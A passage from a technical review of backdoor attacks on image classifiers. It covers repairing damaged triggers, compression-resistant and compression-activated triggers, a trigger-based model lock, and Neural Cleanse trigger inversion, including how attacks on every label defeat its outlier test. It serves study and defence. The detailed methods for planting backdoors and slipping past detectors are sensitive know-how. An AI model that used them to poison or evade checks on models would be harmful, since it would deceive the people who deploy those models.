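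Li and colleagues also propose a test for the diffusion model itself. The user adds enough noise to clean images to erase almost all of their content, lets the model rebuild them, and classifies the results. A clean model should produce pictures of many classes. A backdoored one will often produce pictures that contain the trigger, and the classifier will put most of those in the target class. In a trial with ten clean and ten backdoored models, the test separated the two groups well when the attacker had a target label, but their results overlapped when the attacker only wanted wrong answers.

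A user with enough resources can train a denoiser from scratch instead of downloading one. Wang and colleagues' small autoencoder took only minutes to train, though a diffusion model takes far longer. Fine-tuning a trustworthy diffusion model requires less computation, but the fine-tuning images have to be trustworthy too. When Li and colleagues poisoned 1% of these images, 74.9% of triggered images fooled the classifier.

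## Restoring a damaged trigger before it is recognised

Li and colleagues trained DeepPayload's detector on dim and slanted triggers so that it would recognise them as they appeared. An attacker could instead leave the detector alone and repair what it sees. A denoising autoencoder R would take the corrupted image x̃, rebuild the trigger if it found traces of one, and pass the result to the trigger detector h. The switch equation then becomes

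y = g(x̃)·h(R(x̃)) + f(x̃)·(1 − h(R(x̃)))

Suppose rain has blurred the yellow sticker on a stop sign, and the detector gives it a score of 0.3, too low to change the classification. If the autoencoder sharpens the sticker enough to raise the score to 0.9, the car classifies the stop sign as a speed limit sign.

The restorer processes only the detector's input, so the host model f still receives the unrepaired image. If the restorer were placed in front of both networks, it would alter every image the host classifies and could lower clean accuracy. In front of the detector alone, it can harm performance on clean images only by causing a false detection.

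No published backdoor appears to use this arrangement. How well it would work has to be inferred from related systems and from arithmetic.

### The closest published systems

Some attacks have a similar component but don't use it to repair triggers. IsBad, the attack in *Imperceptible Sample-Specific Backdoor to DNN with Denoising Autoencoder*, uses its denoising autoencoder to create them. The backdoored denoiser from Jiang and colleagues sits in front of a classifier and adds a disturbance of its own, and *BadSR* (2025) does something similar with a network that enlarges images. In *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020), the attacker trains an encoder that hides a short text in an image and a decoder that recovers it. The decoder is almost a trigger detector, but the attacker uses only the encoder to activate the backdoor.

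Defenders already use the same layout. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) puts a custom-trained denoiser in front of a pretrained classifier to help it withstand noise, without changing the classifier's weights. *DE-CROP* (2022) found that this works poorly when there is little data to train the denoiser. An attacker would have enough training data, but would have to guess what kinds of damage to expect.

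A ready-made denoiser probably wouldn't restore the trigger. *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2020) reports that an autoencoder trained on clean images doesn't fully reconstruct triggers, so it would tend to remove more of a trigger that rain had already damaged. The attacker would also have to judge a restorer by how the detector responds, not by how good the images look. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), a classifier was less accurate on noisy images that a diffusion model had cleaned in many steps than on those it had cleaned in one.

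The most closely related work comes from steganography, the practice of hiding messages in innocent-looking material. *PRIS* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) hides one picture inside another. It uses a small network to clean the combined image, a second network to extract the hidden picture, and a third to clean the extracted picture. Yang, Xu and colleagues train the hiding and extraction network first, then the two cleaning networks while the hiding and extraction network stays fixed, and finally all three together. The middle stage resembles an attacker training a restorer for a finished detector.

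The cleaning networks helped only a little. Under random noise, the typical error in the recovered picture was about 9.1 brightness levels out of 255 without them, 8.8 with the network before extraction, and 8.7 with both. When the researchers skipped the staged training, using both networks gave an error of about 10.6, worse than using neither. The improvement may have been small because the hiding network had already learned to cope with noise, leaving little to repair. These results don't carry over directly to backdoors, because a trigger detector only has to decide whether a known pattern is present, not reproduce a whole picture. A small improvement could therefore push a borderline trigger over the detection threshold.

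### A sixteen-pixel example

Take a trigger made of 16 black or white pixels, and suppose corruption flips each pixel independently with probability 0.05. A detector that demands an exact match recognises the trigger only if no pixel flips, which happens with probability

0.95¹⁶ ≈ 0.44

The probability that exactly one pixel flips is 16 × 0.05 × 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.37. A restorer that repairs any single wrong pixel therefore raises the recognition rate to 0.81.

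The restorer can't distinguish a trigger with one wrong pixel from a piece of background that happens to look the same, so it turns both into the trigger. Repair therefore increases the number of patterns that activate the backdoor from one to 17, out of 65,536 possible patterns. These are the trigger itself and the 16 patterns that differ from it in one pixel.

The last column of the table assumes that the module searches all 48,841 positions in a 224×224 image and that every patch is uniformly random.

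| Wrong pixels repaired | Triggers recognised | Patterns that activate the backdoor | Expected chance matches per image searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 1 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 81% | 17 | 13 |
| 2 | 96% | 137 | 102 |
| 3 | 99% | 697 | 519 |

A module that reads one fixed position is much safer for the attacker, because with one repair it would misfire on about 26 random patches in 100,000.

Neighbouring pixels in real photographs tend to be similar, so a scattered black-and-white pattern seldom occurs by chance, and the table probably overstates the number of matches. But a restorer that tolerates enough wrong pixels will eventually match very ordinary patches. TrojanNet's triggers have five black pixels, so a restorer that repaired five wrong pixels would turn a blank white patch into a trigger. Real damage also isn't independent from pixel to pixel, because blur and compression affect neighbouring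 pixels together.

A restorer followed by an exact detector accepts precisely the patterns that the restorer turns into the trigger. A single detector that accepted the same patterns would behave identically, so repairing the trigger in a separate network doesn't avoid the trade-off between missed triggers and false activations. Accepting more patterns also gives a defender more patterns to find when reconstructing the trigger from the model.

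*Low-frequency Image Deep Steganography* (2023) deals with an extreme form of this problem. A network that learns to retrieve a secret picture may produce it whatever image it receives, so the researchers train theirs to return a plain black image when nothing is hidden. A trigger restorer would need similar training on stop signs without triggers, which it should return unchanged.

The attacker can also avoid the trade-off by using a larger trigger. Suppose the trigger repeats each of the 16 pixels three times, and the detector takes a majority vote within each group of three. Each group is then wrong with probability 0.00725, compared with 0.05 for a single pixel, and the detector recognises 89% of damaged triggers. A random patch still matches only once in 65,536. However, the trigger now takes up 48 pixels, so people can see it more easily.

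### Why TrojanNet's triggers can't all be repaired

When there are many triggers, the restorer must also identify which one was damaged. Tang and colleagues use all 4,368 patterns with exactly five black pixels, and some of these differ in only two pixels.

If one black pixel turns white, the damaged patch has four black pixels and twelve white ones. Blackening any of the twelve gives a valid trigger, so twelve triggers explain the damage equally well. If a white pixel turns black instead, the patch has six black pixels, and six triggers explain it equally well. When all triggers are equally likely, even the best restorer picks the right one only

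(5/16) × (1/12) + (11/16) × (1/6) ≈ 0.14

of the time after a single flip. Repair would then raise the overall success rate from 44% to about 50%, far short of the 81% for a single trigger.

Two flips can do more harm. If one black pixel turns white and one white pixel turns black, the result is a different valid trigger. This happens to about 7% of triggers in the example. The restorer leaves the new trigger unchanged, and if the attacker has assigned it to a label, the module outputs the wrong label with high confidence.

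Choosing a different set of 4,368 patterns as triggers wouldn't help. To correct any single flip, each trigger needs 17 patterns of its own (itself and the 16 that are one flip away). That would take 4,368 × 17 = 74,256 patterns, but only 65,536 exist.

An attacker with fewer target labels can choose triggers that differ more from each other. If any two differ in at least four pixels, a patch with one flipped pixel is still closer to the right trigger than to any other. At most 364 triggers with five black pixels can be this far apart, because each can lose a black pixel in five ways, the resulting patches must all be different, and only 1,820 patches have four black pixels. A standard construction from coding theory gives at least 273 triggers, which is enough for 43 traffic signs but not for the 1,000 labels of ImageNet.

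### What repair can't bring back

A restorer has only the corrupted image and what it learned in training. Its knowledge of the possible triggers lets it rule out most explanations of the damage, but it can't recover differences that the corruption erased. If T is the trigger that the attacker used, this limit is

I(T; R(x̃)) ≤ I(T; x̃)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The repaired image can't reveal more about the trigger than the corrupted image did.

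Resizing can severely limit what a restorer can recover. When halving an image reduces a TrojanNet trigger to four grey pixels, each pixel's shade depends on how many black pixels the original block of four contained, but not on where they were. Five black pixels can be divided among four blocks in 52 ways, so the 4,368 triggers produce only 52 distinguishable results. Each result corresponds to an average of 84 triggers that no restorer can tell apart.

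If the attacker uses only one trigger, a restorer can redraw it perfectly from the four greys. But the restorer learned the trigger's detail in training, so it would draw the same trigger over any other pattern that produced those greys.

The same limit applies in steganography. *CRoSS* (2023) uses a diffusion model trained on ordinary pictures to recover hidden images. From a phone photograph of the combined image, the method still recovered the general contents of the hidden picture. That might be enough for a person, but not for a detector that needs particular pixels.

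In steganography, the sender can prepare for damage to the hidden message. *Provably Secure Robust Image Steganography via Cross-Modal Error Correction* (2024) sends error-correction information in a text that accompanies the image. Backdoor attackers also tend to make the trigger more robust in advance. *Robust and Transferable Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Image Compression* (2024) chooses image frequencies that survive preprocessing, and *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (2026) designs the attack to account for compression.

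### Training the recogniser on damaged triggers

The other way to tolerate damage is to train the recogniser on damaged triggers, which adds no extra network for an inspector to find. A restorer's main advantage is that it can be placed in front of a recogniser that is already trained. TrojanNet's module, for example, learned to ignore damaged patterns, but a restorer would repair them before they reached it.

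Xue, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Compression-Resistant Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks*, trained a poisoned classifier on triggered images x_b together with compressed copies x_c of them. The training loss was

L = L₀(x_b) + L₀(x_c) + α·L_FC

L₀ is the usual penalty for not giving the target label. L_FC, the feature consistency loss, measures how differently the network's last layers respond to the two versions:

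L_FC = λ₁‖E_m(x_b) − E_m(x_c)‖ + λ₂‖E_(m−1)(x_b) − E_(m−1)(x_c)‖

Here E_m is the response of the last layer and E_(m−1) is the response of the layer before it. Minimising this loss trains the network to respond to a compressed trigger as it does to an intact one. Xue and colleagues chose late layers because early ones respond more strongly to the fine detail that compression removes. They set α to 0.1.

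They tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a VGG-16 on photographs of 100 people from the VGGFace collection. They added 1,000 triggered images and 3,000 compressed ones for CIFAR-10, and 100 triggered images and 300 compressed ones for the faces. The compression formats were JPEG, JPEG2000 and WebP, with JPEG and WebP at quality 50 out of 100. One trigger was a pattern of random noise and another was the word "TEST". The table gives the attack success rates.

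| Dataset and trigger | Training | Uncompressed | JPEG | JPEG2000 | WebP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, noise | ordinary | 100% | 6.63% | 6.20% | 3.97% |
| CIFAR-10, noise | resistant | 99.03% | 98.77% | 97.69% | 98.93% |
| CIFAR-10, "TEST" | ordinary | 99.84% | 85.58% | 86.29% | 86.79% |
| CIFAR-10, "TEST" | resistant | 99.30% | 99.39% | 98.69% | 98.42% |
| Faces, noise | ordinary | 100% | 11.45% | 14.60% | 12.85% |
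| Faces, noise | resistant | 98.60% | 81.75% | 98.45% | 98.50% |
| Faces, "TEST" | ordinary | 99.75% | 96.05% | 95.25% | 95.05% |
| Faces, "TEST" | resistant | 99.95% | 99.45% | 96.05% | 99.10% |

The training restored the noise trigger, although the 81.75% result for faces under JPEG compression contradicts the abstract's claim of more than 97%. The "TEST" trigger hardly needed the training on faces, because large letters survive compression much better than fine noise. Choosing a coarse trigger therefore achieves most of the same effect on faces without special training.

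The resistance partly extended to compression formats not used in training. When the network was trained with JPEG alone, the noise trigger succeeded on 66% to 72% of images compressed with the other two formats. A restorer trained on one kind of damage would probably show a similar drop in performance on another kind.

On faces, the noise trigger performed poorly below JPEG quality 50. Xue and colleagues consider this tolerable because an attacker wouldn't compress the images heavily. But the website or application that handles the images may choose the quality, and a defender could deliberately set it low.

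Clean accuracy was only 0.94 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 0.25 points lower on faces than with ordinary poisoning. The researchers measured it on images they hadn't compressed, so these results don't rule out false activation on compressed ones. In the training set they describe, every image they compressed also carried a trigger and the target label. The network could have learned to associate traces of compression with that label, in which case an ordinary photograph might activate the backdoor after a website compressed it. Compressing clean test images and counting the activations would show whether this happens, but they report no such test.

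They also don't report training on the compressed images without the consistency loss, so its contribution is unknown. On CIFAR-10, using 600 compressed images instead of 300 increased success after compression from 75%–81% to 94%–96%.

### A trigger that unlocks a model

In *Authority Backdoor*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) use a noise-tolerant trigger to protect a model from theft. The model classifies images correctly only when they carry a 3×3-pixel pattern derived from a hardware fingerprint, the tiny manufacturing differences that distinguish one chip from another. Without the pattern, a stolen copy is meant to be useless. The model learns this behaviour by training on triggered images with correct labels and untriggered images with random wrong ones.

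The first version worked until a thief searched for a substitute trigger. This search, much like a defender's trigger inversion, adjusts a pattern and its position until the stolen model classifies images correctly. Yang and colleagues therefore added random noise to all training images. In the table, σ is the standard deviation of that noise, and the other figures are accuracies.

| Model and dataset | σ | With the trigger | Without it | With the thief's pattern |
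|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0 | 94.13% | 6.02% | 94.26% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.9 | 78.48% | 14.34% | 14.18% |
| ResNet-18, traffic signs | 0 | 98.55% | 9.40% | 97.62% |
| ResNet-18, traffic signs | 1.5 | 62.75% | 14.64% | 14.24% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 0 | 53.03% | 5.76% | 14.10% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 1.4 | 18.52% | 12.18% | 12.86% |
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 0 | 85.20% | 6.50% | 86.15% |
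| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 0.48 | 60.88% | 31.95% | 28.10% |

Noise training made the thief's pattern useless, but it also made the models much worse for the owner. On traffic signs, the ResNet-18 lost more than a third of its accuracy with the genuine trigger. The models also became more accurate without any trigger, which is this system's equivalent of false activation. The ViT classified almost a third of CIFAR-10 images correctly without the trigger, and on Tiny ImageNet the trigger made only a small difference to the ResNet-18's accuracy.

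It isn't clear whether the thief searched for a new pattern the second time. Yang and colleagues write that "the same adaptive trigger" stopped working, which could mean they reused a pattern found on the first version. A real thief could run the search again on the noise-trained model.

They call the lock certifiable because it uses randomised smoothing. The model classifies many copies of an image, each with fresh random noise, and returns the most frequent answer. If that answer has a probability of at least p_A, no disturbance shorter than

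R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A)

can change it. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function, and the length of a disturbance is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. For σ = 0.9 and p_A = 0.8, R is about 0.76. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning a single black pixel white changes three colour values by 1 each and has a length of √3, or about 1.73. That is already too long for the certificate to cover.

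Such a certificate would assure the owner that slight damage to a triggered image can't change the answer. It offers much less protection against forged triggers. The genuine trigger turns a wrong answer into a right one, so it must be longer than R on every image it unlocks, and a thief can use a pattern just as long. The model has also learned random wrong labels for untriggered images, so its most frequent answer may well have a probability below one half, in which case the formula guarantees nothing. Yang and colleagues report no values of R, so the evidence that forged triggers fail comes from the experiments.

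Much of the owner's loss of accuracy probably comes from using one network both to detect the trigger and to classify images, since noise strong enough to hide the trigger's exact form also obscures the rest of the image. A backdoor with an attached module could avoid this loss, because the attacker would train only the trigger detector on noisy images and the host model would still classify the original ones.

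## Getting triggers through lossy image compression

Xue and colleagues trained their compression-resistant network on both intact and compressed triggers. An attacker who publishes a poisoned dataset may not be able to get intact triggers to the victim, because large image collections are usually distributed as compressed files, and compression can erase a faint trigger before anyone trains on it. The poisoned images then have no common pattern from which the victim's network could learn a backdoor.

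Li, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Inevitable Encounters*, study how an attacker might prevent this. The sender's encoder turns an image x into a file ŷ, and the recipient's decoder turns the file back into an image x̂:

ŷ = Q(Encoder(x))

x̂ = Decoder(DeQ(ŷ))

Q rounds the encoder's numbers to save space, and DeQ returns them to their original scale. The compression is lossy because rounding makes x̂ differ from x. The attacker controls the encoding but can't change the decoder, since the victim's software chooses a standard one based on the file extension. The files must also have a normal size, open in the normal time and look normal.

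### Why faint triggers disappear

JPEG separates an image's brightness from its colour and cuts both into blocks of 8×8 pixels. It describes each block as a sum of 64 patterns, ranging from a flat tone to the finest alternation of light and dark. The strength of each pattern is a number c, called a coefficient. The encoder divides c by a step size q and rounds the result, and the decoder multiplies by q again:

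c′ = q · round(c/q)

People hardly notice errors in fine detail, so JPEG uses larger steps for the finer patterns. In the standard brightness table at quality 50, the step is 11 for one of the broadest patterns and 99 for the finest. Suppose a trigger adds 30 to a coefficient that was zero. In the broad pattern, 30/11 rounds to 3 and the decoder returns 33, so the trigger survives. In the finest pattern, 30/99 rounds to 0, which erases the trigger.

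People barely notice fine detail in images, so attackers hide invisible triggers there and JPEG discards much of it. When Li and colleagues removed the high frequencies, which carry fine detail, from triggered test images, the success rates of three such attacks fell sharply. *Conditional Backdoor Attack via JPEG Compression* (Duan, Hua and colleagues, 2024) had already found that JPEG weakened the same three attacks more than it weakened BadNets with a visible white square.

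*Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares a fine trigger, which lightens and darkens alternate pixels by 10 brightness levels out of 255, with a coarse one, which does the same to alternate 2×2 blocks. The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10 after JPEG compression. "Double" means the attacker made the trigger twice as strong in the test images as in the training images.

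| JPEG quality | Fine | Fine, double | Coarse | Coarse, double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 44.77% | 89.17% | 52.81% | 98.01% |
| 85 | 0.64% | 0.64% | 47.54% | 98.44% |
| 75 | 0.80% | 0.78% | 23.87% | 94.64% |
| 50 | 0.85% | 0.95% | 3.10% | 52.67% |

The comparison favors the coarse trigger because it had 100 poisoned training images, while the fine one had 20. Yang and colleagues also deleted the finest coefficients without using JPEG. After they removed a quarter of all coefficients, the fine trigger had a success rate of 0.7% and the coarse one had 25.3%, which rose to 88.4% when the coarse trigger was at double strength.

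Rounding the finest pattern's coefficient doesn't fully explain the fine trigger's collapse. At quality 85, the standard rounding step for that coefficient is 30, and a ten-level checkerboard adds about 66 to it, so much of the trigger should survive. Perhaps 20 poisoned images were too few to make the backdoor tolerate the remaining distortion.

### Spending more bits on the trigger

Most of the experiments in *Inevitable Encounters* use learned codecs. A codec is an encoder with its matching decoder, and a learned one is an autoencoder trained to produce small files as well as accurate pictures. *Robust and Transferable Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Image Compression* gives the training loss as

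L = R + λ‖x − x̂‖², with R = −log₂ p(ŷ)

R is the estimated number of bits the file needs, and λ sets how much accuracy matters compared with size. The probability p(ŷ) comes from a model of which codes are common, because common codes can be stored in fewer bits. Many of these codecs build on the variational autoencoder, which represents the code by a probability distribution instead of a fixed list of numbers.

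In that earlier attack, the attacker plants a backdoor in the codec by changing the encoder's weights. Li and colleagues leave the codec free of backdoors and use region-of-interest coding, a common option that lets a sender spend more of a file's bits on chosen parts of a picture. The sender supplies a mask M with a weight for each pixel, and the encoder computes Q(Encoder(x, M)). Learned codecs need a small extra component to read the mask. Li and colleagues add it to the encoder and train it on clean images with the rest of the codec frozen, so the recipient's decoder doesn't change.

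Their first method, Universal Attack Activation, protects a trigger that somebody else designed. It calculates the mask from the triggered image x_p:

M = Norm(Mean|F⁻¹(h(F(x_p)))|)

F splits the image into frequencies, h keeps only the high ones, and F⁻¹ turns those back into a picture of the fine detail. The method averages this picture over the three colours and scales it from 0 to 1 to make a mask, which gives more bits to areas with a lot of fine detail. An alternative mask gives more bits to the pixels that the trigger changed most. Both masks need control over individual pixels, so the method is mainly limited to learned codecs.

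Li and colleagues tested three attacks on CIFAR-10, German traffic signs and celebrity faces sorted into eight classes, resizing every image to 64×64 pixels. FTrojan changes selected frequencies, WaNet bends the image slightly, and BppAttack reduces the number of colour levels. All three succeed on nearly 100% of uncompressed images. The table gives their success rates on a ResNet-18 after compression with the learned codec Mbt-2018, first with bits spread evenly and then with extra bits for fine detail.

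| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTrojan | 12.53% → 94.91% | 30.61% → 89.34% | 31.16% → 92.25% |
| WaNet | 77.58% → 98.43% | 72.32% → 93.85% | 79.00% → 98.85% |
| BppAttack | 44.17% → 96.23% | 42.25% → 87.23% | 32.73% → 95.97% |

Some of the low success rates amount to complete failure. FTrojan's 31% is barely above the 28% that Duan and colleagues measured on eight face classes built the same way when their own backdoor did not fire at all. WaNet holds up better because bending an image also moves its broad shapes. But its resistance depends on the classifier, and it succeeded only 16.7% of the time with MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10.

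The extra bits helped clean-label attacks less. Sleeper Agent rose from 10.0% to 45.2% and Narcissus from 17.3% to 50.3%. The method also has side effects that a recipient might notice. In the ResNet-18 tests, clean accuracy was 1.0 to 5.3 points below that of a model without a backdoor. Traffic-sign files protected for FTrojan averaged 1.04 KiB, against 0.79 KiB with ordinary compression by the same codec. This 31% increase is hard to reconcile with the requirement that file sizes be normal, although a recipient who has never seen an ordinary copy of the dataset has nothing to compare it with.

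### A control for a second, accidental trigger

Li and colleagues compress each ordinary image with a mask taken from a randomly chosen poisoned image. If only the poisoned images received extra bits, the classifier could learn to recognise the unusual compression and ignore the original trigger, so a high success rate would not show that the trigger had survived.

The researchers checked the result on traffic signs by removing the triggers from poisoned images while keeping the masks. The classifiers still gave the target label to 41% to 48% of these images. When the researchers also replaced the masks with random ones, the rate fell below 1%. They conclude that their method revives the original triggers and doesn't introduce new ones, and they attribute the higher rates to a correlation between the masks and the triggers' frequencies.

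Judging by the figures, the control appears to have only partly worked. A poisoned image gets a mask that follows its own edges, while an ordinary image gets one that follows the edges of some other picture. The classifier can learn this difference without using the trigger. Giving every ordinary image a mask calculated from its own fine detail would be a cleaner control, because extra sharpness along the edges would then predict the label much less well.

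In another test, Li and colleagues replaced half or all of the ordinary training images with uncompressed ones. FTrojan with extra bits still succeeded on 89% to 90% of triggered traffic signs, so the attacker doesn't need to encode the whole dataset. But when all the ordinary images are uncompressed, the network may learn to treat compression itself as the trigger, which is also a risk with Xue and colleagues' training set.

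### Compression as the trigger

Some attackers use compression itself as the trigger. Duan and colleagues built a classifier that labels a stop sign correctly until somebody saves the picture as a JPEG, and then labels it "left turn". They control the victim's training and adjust JPEG's step sizes together with the classifier's weights, so that the network learns the effects of JPEG compression in general. Standard JPEG files activated the backdoor more than 97.5% of the time at quality 90 and more than 99% at lower qualities. When the step sizes were fixed during training, the backdoor responded much less reliably to other quality settings.

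Other changes to the image, such as JPEG2000 compression or random noise, did not activate the backdoor. Still, JPEG is so common that ordinary users would routinely set it off. Duan and colleagues acknowledge this and propose a version that also requires a secret trigger in the image.

ECA, an attack from 2023, also marks poisoned images with an extra round of JPEG or WebP compression. This mark is much less useful if the whole dataset is compressed, because the ordinary images then have compression artefacts too. Li and colleagues found that both ECA and the JPEG-activated attack succeeded less often in this setting. However, they tested the JPEG-activated attack with fixed JPEG settings instead of its original joint training.

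The second method, the Compression-Adapted Attack, uses uneven compression damage as the trigger, so the attacker adds nothing to the picture. The attacker compresses ordinary images evenly and poisoned ones with a mask shaped like a checkerboard or a set of concentric squares. The light areas of the mask keep more fine detail than the dark ones. The method needs only region-level control over compression, so it also works with traditional codecs. To activate the backdoor later, the attacker must compress the input with the same kind of mask.

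On a ResNet-18 with 5% of the training data poisoned, this method succeeded on 97.2% of CIFAR-10 images with JPEG and on at least 99.5% with JPEG2000, BPG and three learned codecs. With Mbt-2018, clean accuracy stayed within 0.3 points of a clean model's on all three datasets. Poisoning 2% of CIFAR-10 still gave a 98.9% success rate. File sizes rose by 2% to 3%.

The trigger is also hard to see. Its peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of image quality, was 37.4 decibels, or a typical error of about 3.4 brightness levels per pixel. A BadNets patch scored 21.8 decibels, or about 21 levels. People who tried to spot altered images misjudged 52.4% of them, about the rate expected from guessing, compared with 8.3% for BadNets. A visible patch is easy to beat on these measures, but Li and colleagues argue that comparing their trigger with invisible ones that no longer work would be pointless.

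Several defences had little effect. Fine-Pruning left the backdoor working on all three datasets, and STRIP could not separate triggered images from clean ones. The attack still succeeded 98.7% of the time when the test images were lightly blurred. A fine-tuning method called FST looked more promising than the filters that try to clean each image.

### When the recipient compresses the images again

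Li and colleagues describe their aim as recovering triggers from decompressed images, but their method works at the sender's end, where extra bits prevent some of the damage from compression. Repairing the triggers after decompression would mean working only with what the damage left. The decoder needs no special training and rebuilds the trigger as it does any other detail.

This protection covers only compression that the attacker controls. Li and colleagues compressed the traffic signs a second time with ordinary JPEG and measured the success rates again. A 2×2 mask divides the image into four large squares, and an 8×8 mask into 64 smaller ones.

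| Attack | Not recompressed | Quality 90 | Quality 75 | Quality 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTrojan with extra bits | 89.34% | 25.56% | 17.87% | 10.83% |
| Compression-Adapted, 2×2 mask | 100% | 97.08% | 95.65% | 79.59% |
| Compression-Adapted, 8×8 mask | 100% | 96.57% | 88.87% | 73.27% |

The second compression allocates bits independently of the trigger and discards the fine detail that the first one preserved. A contrast between sharp and blurred regions survives better, probably because JPEG can't sharpen the blurred regions and doesn't completely blur the sharp ones. Strong recompression also lowers clean accuracy for the recipient, from 99.1% to 90.0% at quality 50 with the 8×8 mask.

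Blurring all the training images before training had a similar effect. The strongest blur that Li and colleagues tried reduced the success rate to 96.2% with the 2×2 mask and 80.7% with the 8×8 mask, but they don't report clean accuracy for this test.

An attacker who doesn't know which codec will be used has a further problem, because a trigger designed to survive one may not survive another. Li and colleagues redesigned the Narcissus trigger to survive one learned codec, Cheng-2020, which raised its success rate on traffic signs from 23.5% to 67.5%. With a different learned codec, ELIC, the same trigger succeeded only 11.1% of the time. For the sticker on the stop sign, the car's own software does all the compressing, so the attacker can't protect the trigger in a file beforehand and has to rely on a sticker coarse enough to survive.

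## Detecting a backdoor by reconstructing its trigger from the model

A car maker that downloads a traffic-sign classifier doesn't know whether it has a backdoor, and doesn't have the sticker that would trigger one. The car maker can still search for a pattern that makes the classifier label every image "speed limit". If a very small pattern is enough, the classifier probably has a backdoor. This search is called trigger inversion, and most versions of it build on the one that Wang, Yao and colleagues described in *Neural Cleanse* (2019).

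A pattern that makes a clean classifier label every picture a speed-limit sign usually has to change a lot of the picture. If the classifier has a backdoor for that label, the trigger already has this effect, so the smallest working pattern can't be larger than the trigger. Attackers keep triggers small to avoid notice, so the backdoor's target label should need a much smaller pattern than the other labels.

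### How Neural Cleanse searches

The defender needs the model, some correctly labelled clean images and a graphics processor. Taking one label at a time, the method looks for a mask m and a pattern δ, and pastes the pattern onto each clean image x as Gu and colleagues pasted their sticker, which gives an altered image x′. Here, though, the mask can take any value between 0 and 1, so the pattern may cover a pixel only partly. Over all the clean images, the search minimises

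Σ ℓ(y_t, f(x′)) + λ·|m|

Here f is the suspect model and y_t is the label under test. The loss ℓ is small when the model assigns that label to x′. The term |m| is the sum of the mask values, roughly the number of pixels the pattern covers, and λ sets the weight given to that size. Wang, Yao and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that the final pattern makes the model assign y_t to more than 99% of the clean images.

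There are too many possible patterns to try them all, so the method uses gradient descent. It calculates how a slight change to each mask value and each colour would affect the total, adjusts them all slightly to lower the total, and repeats. This works only if slight changes to the pattern affect the model's output.

### Finding the abnormally small mask

The search produces one mask for each label, or 43 for German traffic signs. Neural Cleanse then gives each mask size s an anomaly index:

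index = |s − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the mask sizes from their median. The factor 1.4826 puts it on the same scale as a standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. The method flags a label if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

Suppose a classifier with ten labels gives masks of size 95, 97, 98, 99, 100, 101, 102, 103, 105 and 20. The median is 99.5. The mask of size 20 is 79.5 away from it, the others are between 0.5 and 5.5 away, and the median of all ten distances is 2.5. The small mask's index is therefore

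79.5 / (1.4826 × 2.5) ≈ 21.4

while the mask of size 95 scores only 1.2. An ordinary standard deviation would make the small mask much less conspicuous, at about three standard deviations below the mean, because the small mask itself inflates the standard deviation.

Wang, Yao and colleagues tested six backdoored models. They had poisoned four themselves with BadNets, and the other two came from an attack that designs a trigger to excite chosen neurons. All six scored above 3, and the matching clean models scored below 2. The method also flagged 23 clean labels in a backdoored face recogniser with 1,283 identities. Searching all of that model's labels took 5.2 hours. Stopping early on unpromising labels cut this to 1.3 hours.

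The recovered patterns didn't always match the originals. In the traffic sign model, the attacker's trigger covered 16 pixels, and the recovered one had a mask size of 14.7 and was in the same place. In one of the other two models, the attacker's square covered 3,481 pixels, but the search found a pattern of size 311 elsewhere in the image. All the recovered patterns still succeeded on more than 97.5% of images.

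A small mask doesn't prove that somebody planted a backdoor. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out in *TABOR* that a gradient search returns some pattern for every label, even in a clean model, and that this pattern may be an ordinary adversarial perturbation. They report that Neural Cleanse fails almost completely when the size, shape and position of the trigger vary. Their method adds penalties that steer the search away from implausible patterns and uses a new measure to judge the results. The method assumes that the trigger is a simple shape or symbol in a corner of the image, which would exclude triggers like WaNet's that bend the whole picture.

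### Why it missed TrojanNet

Tang and colleagues say Neural Cleanse fails to find TrojanNet because the gradients are weak. The TrojanNet module's outputs are below 0.0001 on nearly every patch that isn't a trigger.

The module's outputs come from a sigmoid function, whose slope at output s is s(1 − s). At an output of 0.5 the slope is 0.25, and at 0.0001 it is about 0.0001, or 2,500 times smaller. A search that starts from an arbitrary pattern therefore gets almost no gradient from the module to indicate which of the sixteen pixels to change. The host model, however, responds to changes all over the image, so the search will probably follow the host's gradient and end with much the same mask as it would for a clean model.

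Even if the search found a working trigger for every label, the outlier test could still miss the backdoors. Suppose the mask sizes for ten labels were 14, 15, 15, 16, 16, 16, 16, 17, 17 and 18. The median is 16, the MAD is 1, and the smallest mask has an index of only 1.35, so Neural Cleanse would pass the model.

The test can detect several infected labels, as long as they are a minority. If four masks have size 20 and the other six range from 98 to 103, the small ones score about 13. With five masks of size 20 and five of size 100, the median is 60, so every mask is 40 away from it and scores 0.67.

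Wang, Yao and colleagues assumed that most labels would be clean because an attacker who planted many backdoors in one model would risk discovery. This assumption is reasonable for poisoning, which became much less reliable with several target labels in Tang and colleagues' tests. But their TrojanNet attacked every label in the main image experiments. If they ran Neural Cleanse on those models, the outlier test would have failed even with strong gradients.

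A defender can fix the outlier test fairly easily, for example by comparing the masks with those from a clean model for the same task. A sixteen-pixel pattern that works on a 299×299 image is suspicious no matter how many labels have one. The missing gradient is harder to deal with, and it would also protect a module with a single target label.

### Tolerant backdoors are easier to invert

TrojanNet's strictness also makes it fragile, since slight noise or a mild resize disables it. An attacker may have to choose between a trigger that survives damage and one that a search can't find.

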